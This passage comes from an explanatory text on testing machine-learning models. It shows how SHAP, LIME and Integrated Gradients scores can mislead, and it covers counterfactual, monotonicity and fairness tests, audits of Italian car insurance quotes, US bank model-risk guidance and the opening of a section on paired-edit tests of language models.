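For Integrated Gradients, the user picks a baseline, such as an all-black image or an applicant with average values. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and adds up how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature along the way. The score for feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

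SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The earlier model returns yes when 4a + b + c is at least 5. To explain its output for the input (1,1,1) relative to a reference input of (0,0,0), SHAP starts from the reference, switches the features to their new values one at a time, and credits each change in output to the feature that caused it. It then averages the credit over all six orders. Switching a changes the answer to yes in four orders, switching b in one and switching c in one, so the scores are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With 20 features there are more than 10¹⁸ orders, so for most models programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the scores from a sample. They also usually average over many reference records instead of one.

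LIME generates random variations of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

In the SHAP example, b and c get positive scores, although the nearest counterfactual left both unchanged.

### Why a score of zero does not show insensitivity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give a score of exactly zero to any feature the model ignores, but Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that the model may still use a feature that scores zero. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't respond to the feature. This is easy to miss because the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction, so features with scores near zero seem to have nothing left to explain.

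A model with one feature is enough to show this. Let f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The slope is 1 − 2x, so the output rises until x reaches 0.5 and then falls by the same amount. The Integrated Gradients score is

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 1 − 1 = 0

Yet moving x from 1 to 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 0.25. If the model approves any input with an output of at least 0.2, this change turns a refusal into an approval. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the importance score would have been −0.25 for the same model and input.

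SHAP scores can cancel in the same way. Suppose that having a co-signer raises a loan applicant's score by 10 points if the applicant has no other loan, and lowers it by 10 if the applicant has one. An applicant has both a co-signer and another loan, and the reference applicant has neither. Adding the co-signer before the other loan gives +10 and adding it after gives −10, so the co-signer's SHAP score, which is the average of the two, is zero. But removing the co-signer would raise this applicant's score by 10 points.

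A score can also be zero without cancellation. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The refused applicant from the first section had a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. If the average applicant also has a salary of $75,000 but has savings of $35,000, the SHAP score is zero for salary and −$50,000 for savings. Salary scores zero only because the applicant's salary is average, and a raise to $100,000 would still get the applicant approved.

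*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which the feature relevant to the prediction gets a SHAP score of zero and the other features don't. One is a regression model whose output changes too smoothly for sudden jumps to be the cause. These examples prove that a feature with a score of zero isn't necessarily irrelevant, but they don't show that such cases are common. Raskutti and colleagues knew of no evidence that cancellation is common in practice, at least for a version of SHAP based on causal interventions.

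### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a more general result, which they had first released in 2022. It covers scores of any size, and every scoring method with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for the baseline.
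- Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. LIME is not complete in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem treats the user as running a hypothesis test. For example, the user might have to decide, from the scores alone, whether the output responds to a small change in a certain feature. A good test would usually give the right answer whether the output responds or not.

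Two simple models show why this can be impossible. The first returns x, and the second returns 2x until the output reaches 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Lowering x from 1 to 0.9 changes the first model's output by 0.1 but doesn't change the second's. Because the user sees the same score in both cases, they have to give the same answer, which is wrong for one of the models. Answering at random doesn't help, because a user who answers "it responds" with probability p whenever the score is 1 is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second.

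In general, for the hardest model under each hypothesis,

P(correct if the output responds) + P(correct if it does not) ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the scores and guessed at random would get a total of exactly 1. The argument extends to models with many features because SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, both methods score each feature by its own function, so either of the two models above could be one part of a much larger model.

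The theorem assumes, roughly, that the question concerns only the model's behaviour near the input, while the baseline extends further away. It also assumes that the class of models includes some that behave alike near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Feature-importance scores can show how sensitive a model is to a feature if the model is linear or the change is infinitesimal. A linear model that is flat near the input is flat everywhere, and the user can divide a feature's SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average to get the exact weight, unless that distance is zero. For an infinitesimal change, the slope at the input gives the output's exact response, and programs can compute this slope directly for a neural network. For example, the slope of x(1 − x) at x = 1 is −1, which correctly shows that a small decrease in x raises the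 output.

The slope gives little information about larger changes, though. At x = 0.5 it is zero, although a big enough move in either direction lowers the output. Raskutti and colleagues found this problem in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For the images of 0 that it classified most confidently, the slopes were almost zero for every pixel, because the output had levelled off. Integrated Gradients still produced clear patterns because it also includes slopes from the steeper part of the path. But as a result, its sum no longer describes the model's behaviour near the input.

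### Direct queries and what they cost

The theorem is about the worst case, so scores may still be informative for most models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. This result is more worrying than the theorem, since nobody had designed those models to defeat the scores. The scores may still be useful for some questions.

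*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. A user who wants to know whether a small change in income affects the output can try many small changes in income. The answer doesn't depend on a distant baseline, and the user can see which inputs it is based on.

For ten features, the bound that Bilodeau and colleagues derive on the number of queries is about 20,000 runs of the model. Exact SHAP scores would take more, because ten features have 1,024 subsets, and running each with 100 reference records takes 102,400 runs. Integrated Gradients takes far less computation, often only around 50 steps for all the features together. An auditor with a question about one feature can try 100 values of it in 100 runs, but can't rule out an effect at values in between, just as a sample of random pairs can't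 rule out a rare enough flip.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactual queries can also test whether the features with the highest scores deserve their rank. Mothilal and colleagues, whose three-feature model appears above, ask whether changing a highly ranked feature is enough to flip a prediction and whether keeping it fixed is enough to preserve one. They ran searches for synthetic counterfactuals and defined two measures:

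- Necessity is the number of different valid counterfactuals found by changing only this feature, divided by the number requested.
- Sufficiency is the success rate when the search may change every feature, minus the success rate when this one stays fixed.

If a search always succeeds with every feature free but only 30% of the time with income fixed, the sufficiency of income is 70%.

They tested the top three features from LIME and SHAP on 200 records from each of three datasets. They used two search methods: DiCE, a program that looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another, and the method of Wachter and colleagues.

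| Dataset | Features | Necessity of the top features | Sufficiency of the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | Below 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |
| Adult income | 8 | Low, but less so than for German credit | Near 0 |
| LendingClub loans | 8 | Almost 100% for LIME's top feature when one counterfactual was requested | Below 20% with DiCE |

LendingClub is unusual because one feature, the loan grade, dominates. The company assigns each loan a grade that combines the credit score with other information. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of records, and SHAP did so for 73%.

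Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. Their figures support this, but their measures make the scores look worse than they are. The grade feature has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six different counterfactuals. When the search has to find eight, the grade's necessity can't exceed 75%, however strongly the model depends on it. On German credit, changing the features outside the top three could flip nearly every prediction, but this compares changing 17 features together with changing one. Low sufficiency is also to be expected in a model with many features, because changes to the others can usually make up for one that stays fixed.

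The order of the scores was more reliable. Features with higher scores generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second-ranked feature on the income data, usually education. The ranking was therefore a fair guide to which feature to test first, but not to whether changing it would flip the decision.

Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changed. On German credit, DiCE's two top features were the same for 98% of the records, and LIME ranked them only 13th and 18th. A search may change a feature often because the change counts as small under its distance measure, so the difference in ranking doesn't show that LIME overlooked the two features. The same possibility is a reason to doubt the officer's first place in the model of Boston police stops. On German credit, the scores from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed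 less with DiCE's than with those from LIME and SHAP.

### The hospital triage model

The disagreements were larger for a neural network that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. The network used 222 features. Of these, 13 described how severe the patient's condition was on arrival, 9 were demographic and 200 recorded whether the patient had a particular complaint. Its precision and recall were both 0.81. Mothilal and colleagues computed scores for 200 patients. DiCE ranked the severity features highest, LIME the complaints and SHAP the demographic features. The LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated, although they had agreed closely on the income and LendingClub data.

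An auditor who saw only LIME's scores might have thought that the model hardly used demographic information such as race and gender, while one who saw SHAP's would have had the opposite impression. Mothilal and colleagues note that some of this information may be medically relevant, so even heavy use of it wouldn't prove that the model was unfair.

Part of the difference probably comes from how SHAP handles absent complaints. Most patients have only a few of the 200 complaints. If a patient doesn't have chest pain and hardly anyone in the reference records does either, chest pain gets a SHAP score near zero because the patient barely differs from the reference records on that feature. Adding chest pain to the record might still change the prediction. SHAP gave many complaints scores close to zero, and Mothilal and colleagues assigned tied features the worst rank in the tie, which pushed the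 complaints further down the ranking.

Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. For about 26% of the patients, that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level assigned by the triage nurse. LIME ranked it too low for the purpose of finding which single change was most likely to flip the prediction.

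None of the three rankings settles whether the model responds to a patient's recorded race, but single-feature edits of that field could.

### When disagreement means an error

Two methods that estimate the same quantity can't both be right if they disagree. Two programs that compute SHAP scores for the same input and model, with the same reference records and the same rule for filling in missing features, should get the same result apart from sampling error, which can be considerable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP and LIME give different scores when rerun on an unchanged input, so a difference smaller than this variation isn't evidence of a real disagreement. A user can measure the variation by running each method several times before comparing them.

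Some rankings are unstable because there is no right order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a simulation with two correlated features that had equal effects on the outcome. SHAP's ranking of the two flipped about half the time. Even when one effect was slightly larger, the ranking flipped 48% of the time with ordinary SHAP and 34% with a version meant to account for interventions.

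More often, the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices such as the baseline, the path from it and the way a method alters the input. They argue that scores mean something only relative to these choices, and that researchers should report them. These are the questions behind some common measures, based largely on Raskutti and colleagues' analysis:

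| Measure | Question it answers | Why a zero may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | How much did the output change with this feature on the way from the baseline? | Rises and falls can cancel |
| SHAP | How much does this feature add, on average, to different sets of other features? | Gains and losses can cancel |
| Slope at the input | How does the output respond to a tiny change? | A larger change may have an effect |
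| Retraining without the feature | How much accuracy is lost? | Another feature may carry the same information |
| Single-feature edit | What happens at this particular value? | Another value may have an effect |

Raskutti and colleagues tried such measures on ten kinds of artificial data, each with 18 features. In nearly all the tests, they used the true function in place of a trained model, so they knew which features it depended on. In one test, the features came in almost identical pairs and the function used both members. Integrated Gradients gave both high scores, while the method based on retraining gave them scores near zero because either could replace the other. Both results were correct, since Integrated Gradients measured the function's use of each feature and the retraining method measured the loss of accuracy from removing one, which was hardly any.

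In another test, some features formed chains in which each feature influenced the next, but the function used only the last feature in each chain. A version of Shapley values based on accuracy also assigned importance to the earlier features, because they help to predict the outcome when the last one is missing. These scores are a reasonable measure of the information each feature provides, but an auditor who took them as evidence of sensitivity would report a dependence that didn't exist. Changing only an earlier feature would reveal the mistake, because the function's output would stay the same.

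### Recent tests against measured effects

Scores and counterfactuals sometimes agree. *GradCFA* (2026) presents a method that produces both, and compares its importance scores with SHAP's on data about credit approval, obesity and fetal health. The two sets of scores had the same top feature on all three datasets, but differed more in the lower ranks. A test that held features fixed supported the top rankings. On the obesity data, the search for counterfactuals succeeded only 18% of the time when it couldn't change the most important feature. However, three datasets are a small sample, and when one feature dominates, as the loan grade did, the top rank is the easiest one to agree on.

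In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025), Tan tested six methods for explaining image classifiers, including Integrated Gradients but not SHAP or LIME. Tan hid random parts of each image and measured which parts affected the prediction most and which affected the explanation most. On handwritten digits, the two rankings had an average correlation above 0.6 for all but one method. On small colour photographs, the best method reached only 0.35, and one that had scored 0.61 on the digits fell to about zero. The test is indirect, because it checks whether an explanation changes when an important part is hidden, not whether that part had a high score beforehand. Hiding parts of an image also gives the model inputs unlike its usual ones.

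In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared feature-importance scores with interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and trained a small neural network on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then scored 116 of the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method based on slopes. The three rankings agreed moderately to strongly, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80.

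Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The correlation between the scores and the size of the shift was only about 0.28 for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and they found no reliable correlation with its direction. Three methods can thus agree with one another and still predict the effects of an intervention poorly. The mismatch may arise partly because the scores explained the small network, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, which moved in the expected direction for only 70% to 77% of simple edits to the text.

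Those edits also gave a clearer test, because the researchers knew what they had changed. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They checked how well the scores picked out the internal features whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores reached 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. After a deletion, a feature that had responded to the missing word may be inactive, which puts it close to its usual value in the reference texts. Its score is then near zero, for the same reason that an absent complaint scores near zero in the hospital model.

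## Automated tests of models that use tabular data

Developers can turn a single-feature edit into a short program that compares a model's predictions for thousands of original and edited records each time they retrain it. Before running the program, they have to decide:

- which feature to change, and which values it may take
- how the score or decision should respond
- which records to test
- which summary figures to report
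- how many violations, and how large, count as a failure

The new values should be ones that could occur in use. If the model also receives a figure calculated from the feature, such as a ratio of debt to income, the program has to recalculate it. Records of recent applicants are a good choice if the developers want to know how many people a fault affects. The developers should set the limit for failure before they see any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the model meets.

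### A loan score that should not fall as income rises

Suppose a lender expects that a higher income will never lower an applicant's score. Its model sets the score equal to the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, but subtracts 12 for renters who earn $60,000 or more, perhaps because a few such renters in the training data defaulted. The lender approves applicants who score at least 50. The test adds $5,000 to each of six applicants' incomes.

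| Applicant | Income | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $40,000 | 40 | 45 | Refusal both times |
| Renter | $47,000 | 47 | 52 | Refusal, then approval |
| Renter | $55,000 | 55 | 48 | Approval, then refusal |
| Renter | $58,000 | 58 | 51 | Approval both times |
| Owner | $58,000 | 58 | 63 | Approval both times |
| Renter | $70,000 | 58 | 63 | Approval both times |

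Two of the six scores fall, so the model fails. A useful report includes the share of scores that fell, the largest fall and the number of flips in each direction. The average change alone is not enough, because it is a rise of one point despite the two falls. The total number of flips is not enough either, because one of the two flips is in the right direction, and the renter who earns $58,000 loses seven points without a change of decision.

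The size of the raise matters too. If the test added $20,000 instead, all six scores would rise, because the gain would outweigh the 12-point penalty. A $5,000 raise exposes the fault, but only among renters who earn at least $55,000 and less than $60,000. If they make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The lender should try several sizes of raise, including small ones, on a large sample.

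"Never" means a limit of zero, so one confirmed violation is a failure. For a looser expectation, the lender could allow, say, 1% of scores to fall by more than two points.

### Searches for violations of a monotonic rule

A monotonicity rule requires that the output never fall (or never rise) as a feature increases. When violations are rare, searching for them can be more efficient than sampling records at random. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) compares three ways of searching when the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs.

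The monotonicity rule has two versions. Under weak monotonicity, the output must not fall when the feature rises and every other feature stays the same, as in a single-feature edit. Under strong monotonicity, the output must not fall when the feature rises, even if other features change in any way. An applicant with a higher income would then have to get at least as large a loan as anyone with a lower income, whatever their debts. Few lenders would want that. The experiments used the weak version but allowed several features to rise together.

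A model can break a rule that its training data obey. In one example, longer contracts went with larger loans for all five bank customers in the data. A decision tree that fitted all five records perfectly still gave a high loan to someone with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan to the same person with a contract length of 10.

The simplest of the three methods, property-based testing, generates pairs with a standard software-testing tool. Adaptive random testing chooses each new pair to be as different as possible from those already tried. Sharma and Wehrheim's own method, verification-based testing, has four steps:

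1. Run the model on random inputs and train a decision tree to imitate it.
2. Use a solver to find pairs that break the rule in the tree.
3. Run the real model on those pairs, and stop if one of them breaks the rule there too.
4. Otherwise, add the real model's answers to the tree's training data and start again from the second step.

They tested 90 models, made by applying nine learning algorithms to ten datasets, with a limit of about 1,000 pairs per model. The table shows how many models each method found to violate the rule, for four of the algorithms and overall.

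| Learning algorithm | Models | Property-based | Adaptive random | Verification-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Neural network | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Random forest | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| LightGBM with monotonic constraints | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All nine algorithms | 90 | 42 | 58 | 68 |

Nobody knew in advance which models broke the rule, so the true detection rates are unknown. Every reported violation was real, however, and together the three methods found violations in 77 models. Verification-based testing detected 88% of these models, adaptive random testing 75% and property-based testing 55%. Verification-based testing was also the fastest. The nine models it missed came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and the trees probably approximated them poorly.

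LightGBM has an option that is supposed to guarantee monotonic models, but two of the ten models in this 2020 experiment were not monotonic, and only the most targeted search detected the violations. This result is a reason for developers to test their models for monotonicity instead of relying on the setting.

Some of the violations may not be faults, because Sharma and Wehrheim chose the features partly based on their own assumptions. For the census income data, they required that predicted income never fall as capital gains rose, but the dip in the What-If Tool's census example may have been a real pattern. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), which presents a way to force models to obey such rules, warns that someone could impose one on a feature that should not be monotonic.

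### Searches for unequal treatment

Other programs look for people whose decision would change if only a protected attribute changed. A protected attribute is a feature, such as race or gender, whose use in decisions is restricted by law. Each such person and their altered copy form a responsive pair for that attribute. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou described an early program of this kind, Themis, in *Fairness Testing* (2017). Themis fills in every feature at random, changes the protected attribute and records how often the decision changes. Galhotra et al. found that discrimination was common even in software whose designers had aimed for fairness.

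Later programs are designed to find more violations in the same time. *Fairway* (2020) explains that Aequitas also starts with random inputs, then slightly changes the other features of each violation to find more nearby. According to *Unbiasing on the Fly* (2024), SG uses explanations of individual predictions to guide its search, and ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm to generate new violations from promising inputs. AFT trains a decision tree to imitate the model and searches the tree for violations.

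To judge such searches, researchers need to know how many violations there are to find. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, calculated this with BoxQTE, a solver-based program that maps every region where a tree ensemble breaks the rule. They then gave each of four search programs an hour on each of ten tasks, using boosted ensembles of 50 shallow trees. These are the numbers of violations found in five of the tasks:

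| Data and attribute | Possible inputs that violate the rule | Themis | SG | ExpGA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 2,257 | 1,744 | 6,942 | 155,892 |
| German credit, gender | 2.19% | 2,455 | 649 | 45,311 | 142,362 |
| Adult income, age | 0.36% | 91 | 309 | 6,801 | 94,328 |
| Law school, race | 0.09% | 75 | 0 | 18,481 | 0 |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 12 | 29 | 1,930 | 66 |

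(The paper's own results table labels the law-school attribute as age, but its description of the data and its running times point to race.)

Seven of the ten tasks had violations. AFT found the most on average, but neither AFT nor SG found any in the law-school task. Themis and ExpGA found at least one in all seven. Themis, which tests random inputs, would therefore have served an auditor who only wants to know whether a model ever breaks the rule as well as the best of the newer searches, though ExpGA or AFT would have been better for a developer who wants thousands of examples to study or retrain on.

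No violations existed in the other three tasks, and the four programs each searched for an hour and found none. AFT and SG gave the same result in the law-school task, where violations did exist. BoxQTE proved in less than a tenth of a second that the three tasks had no violations, and averaged about 50 seconds across all ten tasks. Like other solver-based methods, though, it needs access to the trees.

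The percentages in the table, like XCount's results, describe possible inputs rather than real people, and thousands of the violations may be near-copies of one another. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) compares six generators. On one dataset, 14% to 18% of the inputs they produced for a random forest violated the rule for gender. These rates measure how well the generators find violations, because the generators are designed to search where violations are likely.

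*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that such programs typically report that individual violations exist, but not whether the disparities between groups are statistically significant. Themis compares averages, which can hide large effects on a few people, so *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) proposes comparing the extremes of the groups' outcomes instead.

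### Summaries of many counterfactuals

The tests above all start from an expectation about how the model should behave. An auditor who has no such expectation can generate counterfactuals for many records and see which features they change. DiCE can score each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. Mothilal and colleagues used this score to compare DiCE with LIME and SHAP.

An example in the DiCE documentation uses a random forest and the Adult income data. DiCE generated ten counterfactuals for a married 29-year-old woman whom the model had classified as a low earner. Six changed her education, six her type of employer, five her occupation, two her gender and one her marital status. None changed her race, age or working hours. Across 20 people, education had the highest score, at 0.705, and race and gender had the lowest, at 0.075 each. Processing all 20 people took 16 seconds.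 Generating four counterfactuals for one person took 93 seconds with a neural network and a slower search method.

A counterfactual that changes race may also change education and occupation, and those two changes might have been enough to change the prediction. The score of 0.075 for race therefore doesn't mean that race decided 7.5% of the predictions. Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, object that such counts ignore the size and direction of a feature's effect and its interactions with other features.

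The user can instead let DiCE change only one feature, as in the tests of necessity. Race does not require a search, because this version of the data records only two values, "white" and "other". Running the model once more for each person with the race value switched would show whether that person's prediction depends on the race field.

*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) measures how far counterfactuals are from the original inputs, rather than which features they change. For each input, a genetic algorithm starts from random inputs with a different prediction. It keeps those closest to the original, alters some of their values, swaps values between them and repeats the process. The robustness score is the average distance between the original inputs and the counterfactuals found. To compare models trained on different data, Sharma et al. divide this score by the average distance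 between two records of the same class.

| Data | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.387 | 0.486 |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Iris flowers | 0.132 | 0.235 | 0.241 |

On the diabetes data, flipping the neural network's predictions took a change more than six times as large as flipping the decision tree's. Sharma and colleagues take a higher score to mean a more robust model, which is reasonable if small changes are mostly noise or deliberate attempts to cause a wrong prediction. But a model that ignored an important measurement because of a bug might also get a high score, since changes to that measurement would never flip a prediction. A developer could still investigate whenever the score changes sharply between two versions of a model.

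The search takes a lot of computation. For the diabetes model, it used 500 candidates over 300 generations, or roughly 150,000 runs of the model for each patient. For the Adult income data, it took about 500,000 runs for each person. If the search stops before it reaches the nearest counterfactual, the score will overstate the model's robustness. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) adds that CERTIFAI minimises only distance, not the number of changed features.

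Sharma and colleagues also use distance to look for unfairness. Among people an income model classified as low earners, counterfactuals were further away on average for Black people and those recorded as "other" than for the remaining racial groups. The model could produce this gap without using race if the groups differed in education or occupation.

Their test for individuals is more informative. They ran the search twice for each person, once with race fixed and once with race free to change. Freeing race cut the distance to the counterfactual from 1.59 to 1.15 for one person and made no difference for another. Because a genetic search depends partly on chance, an auditor should confirm a shorter distance by restoring the original race in the counterfactual and running the model again.

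### A flip test that compares different people

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool for detecting bias, includes a test that needs no edited records. The test looks up each member of a disadvantaged group, such as women, finds the most similar members of the other group and compares their predictions. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* gives the formula

FT = (F₊ − F₋) / n

where

- F₊ is the number of women with an unfavourable prediction whose nearest men have a favourable one,
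- F₋ is the number of women with a favourable prediction whose nearest men have an unfavourable one, and
- n is the number of women.

FT lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means more of the differences go against women than in their favour. Suppose the test compares each of 50 women with one man. If 12 refused women have an approved neighbour and 4 approved women have a refused one, FT is (12 − 4) / 50, or 0.16. If the counts were 8 and 8, FT would be zero, although 16 women would still have a different result from their neighbour. An auditor should therefore look at both counts as well as FT.

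The flip test compares each woman with her nearest male neighbour instead of changing her gender, so the two people's other features may explain a difference in their predictions. For example, the loan rule from earlier doesn't use gender. It adds salary to five times savings and approves the loan at $225,000. A woman with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $29,000 scores $220,000, and the lender refuses her. If the nearest man has the same salary and savings of $31,000, he scores $230,000 and gets the loan. The pair adds one to F₊, even though changing only the woman's gender would not change her score.

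If women in the records tend to have slightly lower savings than their nearest men, FT will be positive for a model that ignores gender. FT can also be zero for a model that penalises women, if their nearest men have slightly lower savings than they do.

The flip test compares real people and needs only predictions that the company already has, so it is an easy way to find records worth examining. The auditor can then change only the gender in the 16 flagged records and see how many predictions still flip.

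### Audits of Italian car insurance

Outsiders can test a system in use by changing one feature at a time if it has a public form. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) requested quotes from a popular comparison website for 2,160 invented drivers. EU law forbids insurers to set prices by gender, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator asked them not to consider a driver's country of birth. The website still required both gender and birthplace.

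Prices on a live website can change for reasons unrelated to the edit, such as an insurer updating its rates. Fabris and colleagues therefore requested quotes in blocks of 12, one for each combination of two genders and six birthplaces, in random order and with everything else the same. In the last 71 of the 180 blocks, they also repeated the first query to measure how much prices varied by chance. They didn't do this in the earlier blocks because of a mistake in the design.

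The first audit collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies in July 2020. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and more personal features. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes for pairs of drivers who differ in only one feature. A positive difference means the first driver in the pair pays more.

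| Comparison | Median difference, 2020 | Pairs within €5, 2020 | Median difference, 2024 | Pairs within €5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome or Milan | €7 | 5% | €2 | 71% |
| Born in Naples or Milan | €53 | 6% | €113 | 4% |
| Born in Ghana or Milan | €84 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Born in Laos or Milan | €78 | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Born in Morocco or Milan | Not tested | Not tested | €252 | 0% |
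| Born in China or Milan | Not tested | Not tested | €128 | 4% |
| Woman or man | €0 | 39% | €0 | 78% |
| Identical queries | €0 | 89% | €0 | 98% |

Birthplace clearly affected the quotes in both years. The drivers in each pair were otherwise identical, so differences in age, car or claims record can't explain the gap, as they could in a flip test. In extreme cases in 2020, a driver born in Laos got a quote €1,000 higher than one born in Milan. Only about 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so insurers could hardly have had enough data to estimate their risk. Fabris and colleagues suspect the surcharge came from somebody's judgement, possibly an inadvertent one.

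The median alone can hide a feature's effect, as the results for gender show. In 2020 gender affected the quotes, but the median difference was zero because it raised women's prices about as often as men's. The quotes were within €5 of each other in only 39% of the pairs, compared with 89% for identical queries. The middle 90% of differences ranged from €173 in women's favour to €187 in men's.

Those figures describe the whole website rather than one pricing model. An edit could change a company's quote or remove the company from the results. Among the pairs in which the cheapest quote favoured men the most, the company with the man's cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84% of the time. To check that the website wasn't the only cause, Fabris and colleagues requested 288 quotes directly from one insurer and found that gender and birthplace affected its prices too. Four of the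 nine companies on the comparison site didn't appear to use either feature.

The median surcharge for drivers born in Naples was twice as high in 2024 as in 2020, but this doesn't prove that discrimination got worse. Rondina and colleagues left out 18-year-olds and residents of Rome, and the companies on the website may have changed. They also tested features that the first audit had held fixed. For example, drivers without qualifications were quoted a median of €99 more than drivers with a master's degree. The figures also don't show how much real drivers overpay, because both audits gave every combination of features the same weight, however rare it is among drivers.

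### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks have long had to satisfy supervisors that their models work. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on model risk that had applied since 2011. A Federal Reserve cover letter confirms the replacement.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that testing may include trying a model on new data, comparing alternative assumptions and critically assessing the quality and relevance of its inputs. For models whose theoretical basis is hard to evaluate, it suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could reasonably use single-feature edits for any of these purposes, although the guidance doesn't tell banks to do so or use the word "sensitivity".

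The agencies don't require any other test either. Their guidance is not enforceable, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot.

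According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and the three agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. The consultancy KPMG welcomed the change, arguing that banks had often designed tests under the 2011 guidance just to show that they had covered sensitivity and stability. Banks now have more freedom to concentrate on the expectations that matter for a particular model, but also to skip sensitivity tests altogether.

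## Automated tests of language models

A lender can also have a language model read each application and decide whether to approve it. If applicants describe themselves in a paragraph, there is no list of fields to change one at a time. Somebody has to decide what counts as a feature. It could be a word, a sentence or a concept such as religion or tone. A concept may appear in several places or only be implied.

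It is hard to change only one feature of a text. To change a patient's gender in a medical case, a tester might replace "male" with "female", swap the pronouns or pick a new first name. Each edit also changes the wording, and Yang, Levy and colleagues point out in *Compared to What?* (2026) that the model may be responding to the wording. Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a compound treatment.

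Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answers in 14.1% of cases, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the first. An auditor who had only the first figure might have reported that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

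Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of each edit with that of a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. They applied this method to an earlier study that had reported that models' treatment advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a task where models infer people's occupations from short biographies.

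Language models usually have a random element too, so the same prompt can get different answers on different runs. An automated test has to deal with all three problems.

### From applications to pairs

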